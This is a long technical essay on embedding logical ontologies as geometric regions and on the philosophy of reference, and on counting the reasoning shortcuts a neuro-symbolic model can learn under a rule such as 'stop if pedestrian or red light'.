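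The substitute loss can be 0 even when the axiom doesn't hold. If "female" and "parent" are the same ball of radius 1, and "mother" is another ball of radius 1 centred on the edge of the first, the loss is 0 but much of the overlap between "female" and "parent" lies outside "mother".

A more basic problem is collapse. If every class is the same ball, all distances are 0 and all radii are equal, so every containment axiom has a loss of 0. Every dog is then an animal, but every animal is also a dog. Separation axioms penalize this solution, since two identical balls of radius 0.5 that should be disjoint have a loss of 1. But with a margin of zero, the balls can still shrink to radius 0. An empty ball fits inside another empty ball and overlaps nothing, so containment and separation both hold vacuously.

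In *Knowledge Base Embeddings*, Bourgaux, Guimarães and colleagues (2024) refuted the original paper's theorem that the axioms are consistent if the margin is zero or negative and the loss reaches 0. Their counterexample is a pair of contradictory axioms, "nothing is an A" and "a is an A". The method turns the individual a into a small class of its own, so one empty ball can represent both a and A with a total loss of 0. They point out that the theorem needs a strictly negative margin. But with a negative margin, two classes with the same members can never reach a loss of 0, because each ball would have to lie strictly inside the other.

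Negative examples also work against collapse. Kulmanov and colleagues note that the models they find without negative examples are usually underspecified. They therefore take axioms of the form "every C has some relation to a D", replace one class at random and penalise the model for satisfying the result. The altered axiom is usually false, though this isn't guaranteed. Methods that use boxes instead of balls can have the same need. Lourenço, Morgan and colleagues (2026) observe in *BoxLitE* that lists of facts rarely include negative ones, and that without them their own box-based method would tend to give every possible fact a high score.

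### What the balls were good for

*EL Embeddings* tested its model on predicting which proteins interact. The data combined the Gene Ontology, which had more than 45,000 classes and 100,000 axioms, with facts linking proteins to their functions and known partners. For each pair of interacting proteins in the test set, the model ranked candidate partners for one of the two. The table shows how often the true partner ranked in the top 10 or 100, and its average rank, leaving out interactions already used elsewhere. TransE is an older method that uses points and arrows but no regions. Resnik's measure compares proteins by their functions in the ontology.

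| Organism and method | In top 10 | In top 100 | Average rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yeast, TransE | 13% | 54% | 330 |
| Yeast, Resnik | 18% | 49% | 663 |
| Yeast, balls | 23% | 75% | 187 |
| Human, TransE | 11% | 44% | 737 |
| Human, Resnik | 10% | 28% | 2,475 |
| Human, balls | 22% | 70% | 622 |

TransE was also given the ontology, flattened into a graph, so the improvement probably comes from how the ball model uses the axioms and not just from extra data. But the scores count correctly predicted partners. They don't measure how many axioms the trained balls satisfied, or whether the ball for a given function contains the proteins that have it.

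### Boxes

Replacing balls with boxes fixes the problem with "and". A box has a lower and an upper limit in each dimension. The overlap of two boxes is another box, whose limits in each dimension are the larger of the two lower limits and the smaller of the two upper ones.

Some box methods also represent relations better. In BoxE, from 2020, a relation has two boxes, one for each of the individuals it connects. Each individual has a position and a second vector, called a bump, that shifts the position of whatever it is related to. A parent can then have several children, because many points fit in the second box. Box²EL, the method of *Dual Box Embeddings for the Description Logic EL++* (2023), represents relations the same way, and the paper includes a proof that the boxes satisfy every axiom if the loss is 0. According to the paper, training might not reach 0 in practice.

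Bourgaux and colleagues show that reaching a loss of 0 also causes a problem. In Box²EL, it forces all the bumps to be zero, and without bumps everything in a relation's first box is related to everything in its second. Suppose the axioms are "every dog owner owns a dog" and "every cat owner owns a cat". Dog owners and cat owners are then both in the first box for "owns", and dogs and cats are both in the second. The embedding satisfies both axioms, but in it every dog owner also owns a cat, which is false and was never stated as an axiom.

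Boxes still represent "or" and "not" poorly, because two boxes combined do not generally form a box, and neither does the space outside one. These shapes are not *convex* either. A shape is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. Most methods use convex regions, partly because they are easier to compute with and partly because of a theory in cognitive science that natural concepts are convex.

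BoxLitE represents the complement of a class as a second box, instead of as everything outside the first. In one dimension, ignoring a small safety gap, a class that runs from L to U has a complement that runs from −s − L to s − U, where s is a fixed size. With s = 4 and "dog" running from −4 to −1, "not dog" runs from 0 to 5. Applying the formula again gives −4 to −1, so "not not dog" is "dog". The two boxes stay apart as long as L + U is at most −s, and the method reserves one dimension per class to enforce this condition. A point at −0.5 is in neither box, so whether that individual is a dog is unknown in the embedding.

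BoxLitE's main attraction is that it treats axioms as hard constraints, not penalties. In each dimension, "every dog is an animal" requires the lower limit of "animal" to be at most that of "dog", and its upper limit to be at least that of "dog". Among the boxes that satisfy all such inequalities, the solver looks for those that best fit the facts. Because the problem is convex, the solver cannot get stuck in a solution that is only locally best. The tradeoff is a simpler language, which doesn't allow "and" in an axiom's condition and so cannot express "everyone who is female and a parent is a mother".

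### Cones

Özçep, Leemhuis and Wolter (2023), in *Embedding Ontologies in the Description Logic ALC by Axis-Aligned Cones*, handle negation more thoroughly. They represent each class as a cone with its tip at the origin, formed by choosing one of four ranges in each dimension: all numbers, the non-negative numbers, the non-positive numbers, or only 0. The negation of a class is its polar cone, which contains every vector at an angle of at least 90 degrees to everything in the class.

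For example, in two dimensions, "dog" could be the positive half of the horizontal axis and "cat" the positive half of the vertical axis. They meet only at the origin, where no individual may be placed, so nothing is both a dog and a cat. "Not dog" is the left half of the plane, including the vertical axis, so it contains every cat.

"Dog or cat" is defined as "not (not dog and not cat)". "Not cat" is the lower half of the plane, so "not dog and not cat" is the lower left quarter, and its negation is the upper right quarter. An individual at the point (1, 1), which is in this quarter but on neither axis, is a dog or a cat, but the embedding doesn't specify which. Özçep and colleagues consider this an advantage, because often that is all anyone knows about an individual.

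| Shape | "C and D" | "C or D" | "not C" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball | approximate | no | no |
| Box | exact | no | only through a substitute such as BoxLitE's |
| Axis-aligned cone | exact | yes, including some points in neither C nor D | yes, though some points are in neither C nor "not C" |

Balls and boxes can't express a general "not", but they can keep two classes apart, which is enough to express "nothing is both a dog and a cat". Cones express the most, but Bourgaux and colleagues noted in 2024 that the work on them was theoretical and had no implementation, while most of the ball and box methods had been implemented.

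### Faithfulness

Satisfying the axioms isn't enough, because an embedding can also make statements true that the axioms don't support, as in the example where all dog owners own cats. An embedding is *strongly faithful* if everything true in it follows from the ontology. If it also satisfies the ontology, then the statements true in it are exactly those the ontology entails. *Weak faithfulness* requires only that everything true in the embedding be consistent with the ontology.

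*Strong Faithfulness for ELH Ontology Embeddings* (Lacerda, Ozaki and Guimarães, 2023) describes strong faithfulness as extremely desirable for axioms but undesirable for facts in a system meant to predict new facts. If the ontology states only that Rex is a dog, a strongly faithful embedding can't place Rex among the guard animals, even if all similar dogs are there. The collapsed embedding fails on the axioms because it makes "every animal is a dog" true, which does not follow from "every dog is an animal". EmEL, a ball method that also handles axioms about relations, fails in a similar way. If every parent of someone is also an ancestor of that person, EmEL gives both relations the same arrow, which makes every ancestor a parent.

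Whether a strongly faithful embedding exists depends on the shape of the regions and the number of dimensions. Lacerda and colleagues study ELH, a language with "and" and relations but without "or" or "not". One dimension is enough if regions may consist of scattered pieces, but not if they must be convex. For example, Bella is a dog, a pet and female, while Rex is known only to be a dog, Goldie only to be a pet and Jane only to be female. On a line, convex regions are intervals, so the intervals for dog, pet and female must each stretch from Bella to one of the other animals. At least two of those animals are on the same side of Bella, so the interval that reaches the farther one also covers the nearer one. The embedding might then make Rex female, although nobody stated this.

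More dimensions solve this problem. Lacerda and colleagues prove that every ELH ontology whose axioms are in a standard simple form has a strongly faithful embedding with convex regions. The construction starts from a *canonical model*, an imaginary world in which exactly the entailed axioms hold. For each class, this world contains a representative member with only the properties that follow from the axioms. Each class gets its own coordinate, which is 1 for its members and 0 for everything else. Suppose the only axiom is "every dog is an animal", and the coordinates stand for "dog" and "animal" in that order. The representative dog is then at (1, 1) and the representative animal is at (0, 1). The region for a class is the smallest convex shape that contains its members, so "dog" is the point (1, 1) and "animal" is the line segment from (0, 1) to (1, 1). "Dog" lies inside "animal", as the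 axiom requires, but "animal" doesn't lie inside "dog", because the axiom doesn't entail that every animal is a dog.

Özçep and colleagues prove that an ontology in ALC, a richer language that includes "or" and "not", is consistent if and only if some arrangement of axis-aligned cones satisfies it. The cones can also be faithful if the embedding is allowed to leave some questions open. Lourenço and colleagues prove that every consistent ontology in BoxLitE's language has a faithful arrangement of boxes.

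These theorems prove that a faithful arrangement exists, but training may still produce an unfaithful one. In BoxLitE, any solution to the inequalities satisfies the axioms. Bourgaux and colleagues found that for many other methods, especially those with working software, the properties claimed in the literature either do not hold or cannot all hold in the same embedding. The constructions also need many dimensions. With one dimension per class, an ontology the size of the Gene Ontology would need more than 45,000, whereas the best ball embedding in the protein experiment used 50.

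A perfectly faithful embedding can still have the wrong grounding. If the ontology has the same axioms for dogs and cats, swapping their regions keeps every axiom true, as in the example of the pedestrian and the red light.

### A reasoner that shapes the vectors through its answers

Adamski and Potoniec, in *Reason-able Embeddings*, represent each class as a plain vector instead of choosing a shape for it. A neural network, the *reasoner head*, takes the vectors for two classes, C and D, and estimates the probability that every C is a D. Other parts of the head combine vectors, so that it can compute one for "dog and not pet" from those for "dog" and "pet". The head never receives the axioms as input. They affect the vectors only through training, which compares the head's answers with what follows from the ontology and adjusts both the head and the class vectors.

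Several ontologies can share one head, each with its own set of vectors. Adamski and Potoniec report a negligible difference in reasoning performance between a shared head and a separate one for each ontology. This suggests that the shared head learns something general about how "and", "not" and "every" work, since it can't just store the answers for one ontology. A user could therefore replace one ontology with another by training new vectors for the existing head.

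The method handles all of ALC's operations, but it loses the guarantees that come from representing concepts as regions. If the region for "dog" lies inside the region for "animal", and "animal" lies inside "living thing", then "dog" must also lie inside "living thing". A reasoner head can predict the first two inclusions correctly and still get the third wrong.

### Hierarchies that nobody asked for

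Language models learn from text without being told to put "dog" inside "animal". Park and colleagues, in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (2024), looked for a hierarchy in two families of open models, Gemma and Llama 3. They estimated vectors for more than 900 concepts from WordNet, a database that arranges English words by meaning. Their theory predicts that the vector for "animal" is at a right angle to the difference between the vectors for "mammal" and "animal". Going from "animal" to "mammal" would then add something new without changing the vector's component in the "animal" direction, which resembles containment. The measured vectors largely fit this prediction.

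*Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* (2025) objects that such right angles appear in high-dimensional spaces even where there is no hierarchy. Random vectors in a space with thousands of dimensions are nearly at right angles to one another. Suppose, for simplicity, that the words' vectors are exactly at right angles and that each has length 1. Take any n words, choose some of them as a shorter list, and average the vectors in each list. The dot product of the long list's average with itself is 1/n, and so is its dot product with the short list's average. The difference between the two averages is therefore at a right angle to the long list's average, even if the words have nothing in common.

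Park and colleagues also estimated each concept's vector from some of its words and tested it on the rest, which generally scored higher than random words. A meaningless list of words would not pass that test, so the result is good evidence that the models group animal words together, but it doesn't establish that they arrange the groups in a hierarchy.

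## Why axioms alone can leave a term's meaning open

The swaps described so far, dogs with cats and pedestrians with red lights, work only if the axioms treat both concepts alike. Around 1900, logicians encountered a more general version of the problem, which arises even without this symmetry.

### Hilbert and Frege

In 1899 the mathematician David Hilbert published axioms for Euclidean geometry and proved them consistent, assuming that the theory of real numbers is. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frege-Hilbert Controversy* (2007), he did this by giving the geometric words new meanings. "Point" meant a pair of real numbers, "line" a ratio of real numbers, and "lies on" an algebraic relation between them. With these meanings, the axioms are theorems about real numbers, so they can't contradict one another unless the theory of real numbers contradicts itself.

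Hilbert wrote to the logician Gottlob Frege that his "points" could be any system of things, such as love, law and chimney sweep. If the axioms held for those things, so would Pythagoras' theorem. On this view, axioms define a structure that many systems can share. For example, suppose the only axioms are that there are at least two points and that every point lies on at least two lines. Two bilingual people satisfy both axioms if "point" means person, "line" means language and "lies on" means speaks.

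Frege objected that this changes the subject matter. He took an axiom to be a thought about points and lines, and one can reinterpret a sentence but not a thought. The encyclopedia illustrates his objection with an example that neither Frege nor Hilbert used. "Jones had a nightmare" and "Jones didn't have a dream" contradict each other, because a nightmare is a kind of dream. In Hilbert's sense they are consistent, because both are true if "Jones" means the number 7, "had a nightmare" means "is prime" and "had a dream" means "is greater than 12".

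A meaning postulate of Carnap's kind, "whoever has a nightmare has a dream", excludes reading "has a nightmare" as "is prime" and "has a dream" as "is greater than 12", because 7 is prime but not greater than 12. But it still allows reading them as "is a multiple of 4" and "is even", because every multiple of 4 is even. Frege and Hilbert disagreed about what a consistency proof shows, but both accepted that Hilbert's sentences describe an abstract structure with many instances, so the same sentences can be true of different things.

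### Relabelling the objects

Bertrand Russell argued in 1927 that we know only the structure of the world beyond our perceptions. Two systems have the same structure if their members can be paired off so that two members of one are related exactly when their partners in the other are. For example, a group of people has the same structure as a diagram with a dot for each person and a line between any two who know each other.

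Newman (1928), in *Mr. Russell's "Causal Theory of Perception"*, replied that such knowledge would amount to almost nothing. Suppose someone claims that four unseen events stand in some relation that links one of them to each of the other three and links no other pair. Any four things satisfy this claim, because we can pick one, list its pairings with the other three, and let the relation be that list. So we learn from the claim only how many events there are.

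Newman had a reply to the objection that a list of pairs isn't a real relation. If the four events are named a, α, β and γ, then "has a name from a different alphabet" is a real, though trivial, relation that links exactly the right pairs. He saw no way to separate important relations from trivial ones when we know only which things they link. He concluded that we must know at least one relation directly, such as being close in space and time.

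In *Models and Reality*, Putnam (1980) applied this kind of argument to language as a whole, including words such as "cat" and "dog". In *Putnam's model theoretic argument*, Iseda (1997) traces the version below to the appendix of Putnam's 1981 book *Reason, Truth and History*. A world that contains only Fido (a dog), Tom (a cat) and a pebble is enough to show how it works. We can change the interpretation of every word by replacing Fido with Tom, Tom with the pebble and the pebble with Fido.

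| Word | Intended interpretation | After relabelling |
|---|---|---|
| "Fido" | Fido | Tom |
| "dog" | Fido | Tom |
| "cat" | Tom | the pebble |
| "animal" | Fido and Tom | Tom and the pebble |
| "chases" | links Fido to Tom | links Tom to the pebble |

"Nothing is both a dog and a cat" is still true, because Tom isn't the pebble. "Every dog is an animal" is true because Tom is among the new "animals". "Every dog chases a cat" is true because the new "chases" links Tom to the pebble. "Fido is a dog" is true because "Fido" and "dog" now both pick out Tom.

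This works for any sentence. Write π for the relabelling, so that π(Fido) = Tom. A word that applied to a set P now applies to the set of all π(x) with x in P. It follows that

x is in P if and only if π(x) is in the new P

so every simple sentence keeps its truth value. "And", "or" and "not" depend only on the truth values of their parts, and "every" still covers the same three objects. Adding axioms can't exclude the relabelled interpretation, because any sentence that is true in the intended interpretation is true in the relabelled one too.

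Putnam's 1980 paper draws on the Löwenheim–Skolem theorem, a result in mathematical logic about the possible sizes of the worlds that satisfy a theory. Lewis (1984), in *Putnam's Paradox*, points out that the argument doesn't need the theorem, because relabelling is enough if the theory is consistent and the world contains enough things. Lewis also credits Newman with anticipating the argument.

Observation removes some of this freedom. Putnam grants that a theory can get every observable fact right and that words such as "red" and "touches" are fixed for everything people can observe, but other words can still vary. In the small world above, suppose observation fixes "animal" to Fido and Tom. The three-way relabelling then fails, but exchanging Fido and Tom still works unless observation also fixes the direction of "chases".

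### When the other terms fix a term

Whether a set of axioms fixes one term once the others are fixed has an exact answer, which van Benthem (2026), in *Definability and Interpolation in Philosophy*, states as follows. Let T be a set of axioms in first-order logic, the standard logic of "every" and "some", and let P be one of its terms. T *implicitly defines* P if any two interpretations that satisfy T, and that have the same objects and agree on all the other terms, also agree on P. T *explicitly defines* P if it entails a formula

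∀x (Px ↔ φ(x))

where φ uses only the other terms. *Beth's definability theorem*, from 1953, proves that the two are equivalent.

An explicit definition fixes P, so P has no explicit definition if two interpretations satisfy the axioms and agree on every other term but differ on P. Finding such a pair is *Padoa's method*, which nLab's *Beth definability theorem* dates to Alessandro Padoa in 1900. Beth proved the harder converse, that such a pair exists whenever P has no explicit definition. The encyclopedia entry *Beth definability* notes that the equivalence fails if one considers only finite worlds, where axioms can fix a term that no formula defines.

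Padoa's method applies directly to the driving rule, stop ↔ (pedestrian ∨ red light). The working here is an original illustration and doesn't come from van Benthem or from the papers that introduced the rule. A single scene is enough, and all three of these interpretations satisfy the rule:

| Interpretation | Stop | Red light | Pedestrian |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | no | yes |
| B | yes | yes | no |
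| C | yes | yes | yes |

A and B agree on "stop" but differ on "pedestrian", so the rule doesn't define "pedestrian" in terms of "stop". B and C agree on both "stop" and "red light" but still differ on "pedestrian". Even with perfect labels for red lights, then, the rule wouldn't define "pedestrian", because it doesn't determine whether someone is in the road when the light is red.

The rule fixes some cases. If the correct action is "go", both concepts must be absent, and if the car must stop without a red light, there must be a pedestrian. An extra axiom that pedestrians and red lights never occur together would exclude C and give the explicit definition pedestrian ↔ (stop ∧ ¬red light). But that axiom is false on real roads, and it would settle the meaning of "pedestrian" only if something else had already fixed "red light", since A and B would both remain with only "stop" fixed.

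Beth's theorem covers every possible interpretation, but a particular network may be unable to learn some of them. Identifiability theorems for trained models give the conditions under which the data and the network's design leave only the right one.

### Causes and "just more theory"

Many philosophers reply to Putnam that causes fix reference. People use the word "cat" because of their contact with cats, which rules out pebbles as what the word refers to. Putnam answers that a causal theory of reference is "just adding more theory". If we add the sentence "cats cause people to use the word 'cat'" to our beliefs, relabelling can reinterpret "cause" too, so that the sentence is true of pebbles.

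Lewis thinks this confuses the proposed condition with a requirement that some sentence about causes come out true. The condition is that the interpretation of "cat" must actually have the right causal connection to people's use of the word. He adds that the sceptic can still win every debate by asking what the words in each new answer refer to, but that this doesn't make the answer false.

Lewis's distinction seems right, and the driving rule shows why it matters. Suppose a designer adds the axiom "the pedestrian output is on exactly when a pedestrian is present". Training needs some variable to represent "a pedestrian is present". If the only variable available is the pedestrian output p itself, the axiom becomes p ↔ p, which constrains nothing. If the variable comes from labelled images, the axiom does constrain the output, but then the labels supply the connection to pedestrians.

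That doesn't make the causal theory correct. Putnam mentions that textbooks may be the main cause of most people's beliefs about electrons, though "electron" doesn't refer to textbooks. Lewis also thinks causal theories fail in some cases where ordinary descriptions work better, and he looks for the missing condition elsewhere.

### Natural candidates

Lewis, adapting a proposal from G. H. Merrill, argues that some things and classes are better candidates for reference than others. Most classes are arbitrary collections, but a few follow real similarities and differences in nature, which makes them more *eligible*. Eligibility comes in degrees. The class of silver things is more eligible than the class of metal things, which is more eligible than the class of green things. The correct interpretation best balances making our beliefs true with choosing eligible classes. Lewis expects some vagueness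 to remain, because nothing settles exactly how to weigh the two.

This is close to the distinction between important and trivial relations, which Newman had rejected because he thought it absurd to treat importance as a basic feature of the world. Lewis accepts objective similarity as basic, and argues that physicists already do so when they look for fundamental properties such as mass and charge. According to Lewis, Putnam called this idea "spooky" and "medieval-sounding".

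Eligibility would exclude many relabellings. A random mixture of cats, pebbles and clouds would be a poor candidate for the meaning of "dog". Even swapping cats and dogs one for one would give other words less eligible meanings. For example, "brown" would have to apply to each cat swapped with a brown dog, whatever the cat's colour.

The driving rule has no such other words. Pedestrians and red lights are both reasonable classes, so eligibility doesn't favor the correct model over the one that swaps them. It does count against the model whose "red light" output fires for both, since "pedestrian or red light" is a less natural class than either alone. But Lewis's proposal is about what words refer to and doesn't entail that training will find the more natural class.

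Putnam rejected the assumption that we could fully specify how people use a language and still have to ask what its words refer to, so he did not conclude that "cat" might refer to anything at all. In his view, understanding a language means knowing how to verify its sentences, and someone who knows this can simply say that "cat" refers to cats. This answer also requires more than axioms, because checking whether something is a cat involves examining the animal.

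### Which axioms belong to the meaning

The philosopher W. V. Quine doubted that anyone could separate axioms that state part of a word's meaning from ordinary beliefs about the world. Barton, Fabry and Ethier, in *Meaning Holism and Indeterminacy of Reference in Ontologies*, give the example of Newton's law F = ma, which one could read as a definition of force or as an empirical finding. Quine held that language depends on both convention and fact, but that sentences can't be neatly sorted into those two groups. Barton and colleagues also cite Putnam's suggestion that even "cats are animals" could turn out to be false, if cats proved to be robots sent by Martians.

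The relabelling argument doesn't depend on this dispute, since relabelling preserves all true sentences, whether or not they state part of a meaning. But the dispute matters when an axiom has exceptions. Suppose an image shows a police officer waving a car through a red light, and its training label is "go". Under the driving rule, "red light" must then be false, so training with the rule pushes the concept towards the wrong value. The rule describes what cars normally do, but training requires it to be true of every red light.

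Barton and colleagues suggest marking each axiom of an ontology as either a definition or a finding. For example, someone might define a class as vertebrates with a heart, then record the finding that exactly the same animals have kidneys. If someone later found an animal with a kidney but no heart, the marks would show that the animal falls outside the class and that the finding needs revising. Barton and colleagues know of no ontology that does this. The marks would also record the designer's decision about which axioms are definitions, so they wouldn't resolve Quine's objection to the distinction.

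### Indeterminacy in formal ontologies

The same paper shows how an ontology can leave its terms open even when it defines them. In a small example, a chair is anything that has a chair function, and a chair function is a function that belongs to a chair. Even if everyone agrees on the meanings of "function" and "belongs to", which the example leaves undefined, "chair" and "chair function" could mean door and door function, or table and table function. By Padoa's method, the axioms don't define "chair" in terms of "function" and "belongs to". They would define it if something else fixed the meaning of "chair function", but the only definition of "chair function" refers back to chairs.

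Barton and colleagues treat swaps between symmetrical terms, which Garbacz had illustrated, as a special case. They argue that more complicated ontologies are harder to reinterpret, but that reinterpretation always remains possible in theory. They support this with constructed examples and an appeal to practitioners' experience, but do not count how often users of real ontologies misunderstand one another.

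The usual remedy is to add definitions in ordinary language, such as "a chair is a piece of furniture for one person to sit on". These definitions help because readers already connect many of their words to things. Readers may still disagree about borderline cases. One might count a nightstand as a table and another might not, although both accept every axiom.

Pointing at examples can also leave a term's meaning open. In Quine's best-known case, a speaker of an unfamiliar language points to a rabbit and says "gavagai". The word could mean a rabbit, an undetached part of a rabbit or a suggestion for dinner. Lewis concedes that his own condition does little to rule out the second reading, since he considers undetached rabbit parts only slightly less eligible than rabbits, if at all.

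## Counting the wrong concepts that a rule permits

Padoa's method shows that the driving rule does not determine the meaning of "pedestrian", but not how many wrong readings the rule permits. One can count these readings in a neuro-symbolic model with a finite list of concept values.

### The map from true to learned values

Let g be the true concept values of a scene and c the values that the concept extractor outputs. In the driving task both are pairs, where (1, 0) means a pedestrian and no red light, and (0, 1) means a red light and no pedestrian. If the extractor gives the same output for all scenes with the same g, its behaviour can be described by a map α from true pairs to learned pairs, with c = α(g). The correct extractor's map is the identity, α(g) = g. The swapped extractor has α(1, 0) = (0, 1) and α(0, 1) = (1, 0), and leaves the other two pairs unchanged.

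Write β for the rule, which turns concept values into a label, so β(1, 0) = stop. The extractor gets every training label right if

β(α(g)) = β(g) for every g that occurs in the training data

A map that meets this condition without being the identity is a *deterministic reasoning shortcut*. The formula that Marconato and colleagues published in 2023 goes through all the maps the extractor could learn and counts those that meet the condition:

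Σ 1{β(α(g)) = β(g) for every g in the training data}, summed over all learnable maps α

Here 1{…} equals 1 if the statement in braces is true and 0 otherwise. The identity always passes, so the number of shortcuts is this sum minus 1.

There are 4⁴ = 256 maps from the four driving situations to themselves. "Go" follows only from (0, 0), so α must send (0, 0) to itself. "Stop" follows from the other three pairs, so α may send each of them to any of the three. The rule therefore permits 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 maps, of which 26 are shortcuts. Five of the 26, including the swap, only shuffle the three situations, so someone who knew the shuffle could undo it. The other 21 merge situations. For example, if "red light" is the only active concept in all three, nobody can recover from the concept values whether anyone was on the road.

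Marconato, Teso and Passerini (2023), in *Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning Shortcuts*, give a simpler formula for the case where every combination of concepts occurs in training and the extractor can learn any map. If n(y) is the number of concept combinations that lead to label y, the number of label-preserving maps is

Π n(y)^n(y), multiplied over all labels y

The table applies this formula to five rules. The last column shows how many shortcuts remain if the same function has to read each bit without access to the others.

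| Rule | Combinations per label | Label-preserving maps | Shortcuts | Shortcuts with one shared reader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2a + b, for bits a and b | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| a + b | 1, 2, 1 | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| pedestrian or red light | 1, 3 | 27 | 26 | – |
| exclusive-or of two bits | 2, 2 | 16 | 15 | 1 |
| exclusive-or of three bits | 4, 4 | 65,536 | 65,535 | 0 |

The *exclusive-or* of two bits is 1 if exactly one of them is 1. Both 00 and 11 have label 0, and both 01 and 10 have label 1, so 2² × 2² = 16 maps from pairs of bits to pairs of bits preserve the label. If the same function reads each bit separately, it can only keep the bit, flip it, always answer 0 or always answer 1. The two constant functions fail because they always give label 0. Flipping both bits leaves their exclusive-or unchanged, so flipping is the only remaining shortcut. With three bits, flipping all of them changes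 the label, so a shared function has no shortcut.

Separate reading would also remove the 26 shortcuts that the driving rule permits. Suppose the "pedestrian" output could depend only on whether there is a pedestrian, and the "red light" output only on whether there is a red light. An empty road then forces each output to be 0 when its object is absent, and a scene with only one of the objects forces the matching output to be 1. With bits or digits, a designer can impose separate reading by feeding in one image at a time. But a dashcam image shows everything at once, and a network that could pick out the parts relevant to pedestrians would already have largely grounded that concept.

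The condition covers only combinations in the training data. If no training image shows a pedestrian at a red light, α may send (1, 1) to any of the four pairs, and the number of label-preserving maps rises to 3 × 3 × 4 = 36. Three of the 35 shortcuts give the correct concepts on every training scene and fail only when a pedestrian and a red light appear together. One of them sends (1, 1) to (0, 0), so the car drives on.

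All four main designs described earlier, from DeepProbLog to abductive learning, have the same deterministic shortcuts. They handle uncertain concept values differently, but they produce the same label when every value is exactly 0 or 1. Choosing a different design therefore doesn't change the number of these shortcuts.

Real tasks have too many possible maps to count by hand. With 20 yes-or-no concepts there are about a million combinations, and the number of possible maps has more than six million digits. In 2024, Bortolotti and colleagues released countrss, a tool that writes the conditions on α as one logical formula and estimates how many solutions the formula has. According to Marconato and colleagues, the tool works only under the assumption that each learned concept depends on only one true concept, because the formula would otherwise be far too large for current solvers. If this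 assumption ties each output to its own object in a task like the driving one, it excludes the swap before the counting starts.

### What labels can determine

If a rule maps several concept combinations to the same label, labels can't identify the correct extractor, even with infinite data. The 2026 overview by Marconato and colleagues proves this by constructing a second extractor. It matches the correct one except on one kind of scene, whose label also follows from a different concept combination, and there it outputs that combination instead. Both extractors lead to the correct label for every image, so they have the same loss on any dataset.

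Conversely, if every label follows from exactly one combination of concept values, a model that predicts every label correctly must also predict every concept correctly. But such labels already encode the concept values. With the rule 2a + b, for example, the label 2 means that a is 1 and b is 0. So for an extractor that can learn anything, labels guarantee correct concepts only when they amount to concept supervision.

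Yang and colleagues proved a related result in 2024, which Marconato and colleagues restate. It depends on how many concept combinations a rule's labels exclude on average. In the driving task, "go" excludes three of the four combinations and "stop" excludes one, so the average is 2 if half the images are labelled "stop". The highest useful value is 3, where each label leaves only one combination. Below 3, some extractor has a label loss of zero while its concept loss grows without limit.

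For example, suppose a scene has a pedestrian and no red light, and the extractor outputs 1 for "pedestrian" and 0.99 for "red light". The probability of stopping is exactly 1, so the label loss is 0. The extractor gives the true combination a probability of only 0.01, so the concept loss is −ln 0.01 = 4.6. At 0.9999 for "red light" the loss is 9.2, and it grows without limit as the output approaches 1. This is a property of the logarithm, and the share of concepts that are wrong can't exceed 100%. In the driving task, that share stays below 100% if any images show an empty road, because an extractor with perfect labels must get both concepts right on those images. The theorem shows that such an extractor can still give the true combination almost no probability on other scenes.

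### Extractors that hedge

The counting formula covers only extractors that assign all probability to one answer. An extractor can also split its probability between answers. When there is only a pedestrian, for example, it might output 1 for "pedestrian" and 0.5 for "red light". This puts half the probability on the correct pair and half on "both", and the car still stops with probability 1. Marconato and colleagues proved in 2023 that in probabilistic methods every mixture of label-preserving maps also gives perfect labels, so two such maps are enough in principle to produce infinitely many shortcuts. However, an extractor that treats its concepts as independent cannot represent every mixture. An even mix of "pedestrian only" and "red light only" would require outputs of 0.5 and 0.5, which lower the probability of stopping to 0.75.

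In 2025, Bortolotti and colleagues found a condition that makes it unnecessary to rule out infinitely many hedged shortcuts one at a time. A reasoning layer is *extremal* if it is always less certain about a mixture of two concept combinations with different labels than about at least one of them alone. For instance, a mixture of 70% "red light only" and 30% "neither" gives "stop" a probability of 0.7, compared with 1 for "red light only" alone. A layer that rounded 0.7 up to 1 would not be extremal, and it could produce perfect labels even if the extractor always hedged between concept combinations.

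Marconato and colleagues report a theorem for an extremal layer and a task with no deterministic shortcuts. Under the assumptions listed below, any model that reaches the best possible label score has the correct concepts on the kinds of input it was trained on. The intuition is that an extractor that hedges but still gets every label right must spread its probability over concept combinations that all give the right label. Picking a wrong combination from these would produce a deterministic shortcut, and by assumption there are none. The theorem reduces an infinite check for shortcuts to a finite one, but it doesn't remove any shortcuts.

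According to the overview, probabilistic layers and the semantic loss are extremal, and so are Logic Tensor Networks with standard fuzzy operators. The Łukasiewicz operator looks like an exception. An even mix of "neither" and "both" gives two outputs of 0.5. The operator adds these to get 1, so it treats "stop" as fully true even though half the probability is on an empty road.

### When one function reads every item

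In 2023, Wang and colleagues studied a more favourable case, in which a single function reads each item in the input separately, as when the same network reads both digits of a sum. They found that the deciding factor is how the rule treats repeated values. The rule is *unambiguous* if repeating one value in every position never gives the same label as repeating a different value.

Addition is unambiguous. A reader that mistakes every 3 for a 5 answers 10 for 3 + 3, which doesn't match the label, 6. The exclusive-or of two bits is ambiguous because flipping both bits leaves the label unchanged. For example, 0 and 0 give the same label as 1 and 1. A reader that gets every bit wrong can therefore still get every label right.

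For an unambiguous rule over k items, Wang and colleagues proved that as the label error goes to zero,

concept error ≤ constant × (label error)^(1/k)

The exponent makes sense if we suppose that a model misreads a certain digit with probability q. It misreads k copies of that digit in the same way with probability about q^k, and the condition guarantees a wrong label only when that happens. Ignoring the constant, a label error of 1% allows a concept error of 10% for pairs and 32% for groups of four. Under their theorem, halving the permitted concept error requires roughly four times as many training examples for pairs and sixteen times as many for groups of four.

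Addition loses this protection if the training data contain too few sums. Takemura and Inoue's hardest test, for example, used only 0 + 0, 0 + 1, 2 + 3 and 2 + 4. A model must read 0 and 1 correctly to get these sums right. But if the possible labels are 0 to 4, it can read the images of 2, 3 and 4 as 3, 2 and 3, or as 4, 1 and 2, and still get every sum right. A model that learned either shortcut would recognise about 40% of the digits, close to the 41.1% that several methods scored. Adding the sum 0 + 2 would rule out both shortcuts.

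### Which assumptions hold

These results depend on several idealisations:

- The rule and the listed concepts fully determine the labels. This fails when a police officer waves a car through a red light, because the label then depends on something that isn't among the concepts.
- Each input has one correct combination of concept values. Handwritten digits mostly satisfy this, but a pedestrian half hidden behind a van may not.
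- Each combination leads to exactly one label. The two-way driving rule satisfies this. The one-way rule doesn't, since it allows both "stop" and "go" on an empty road.
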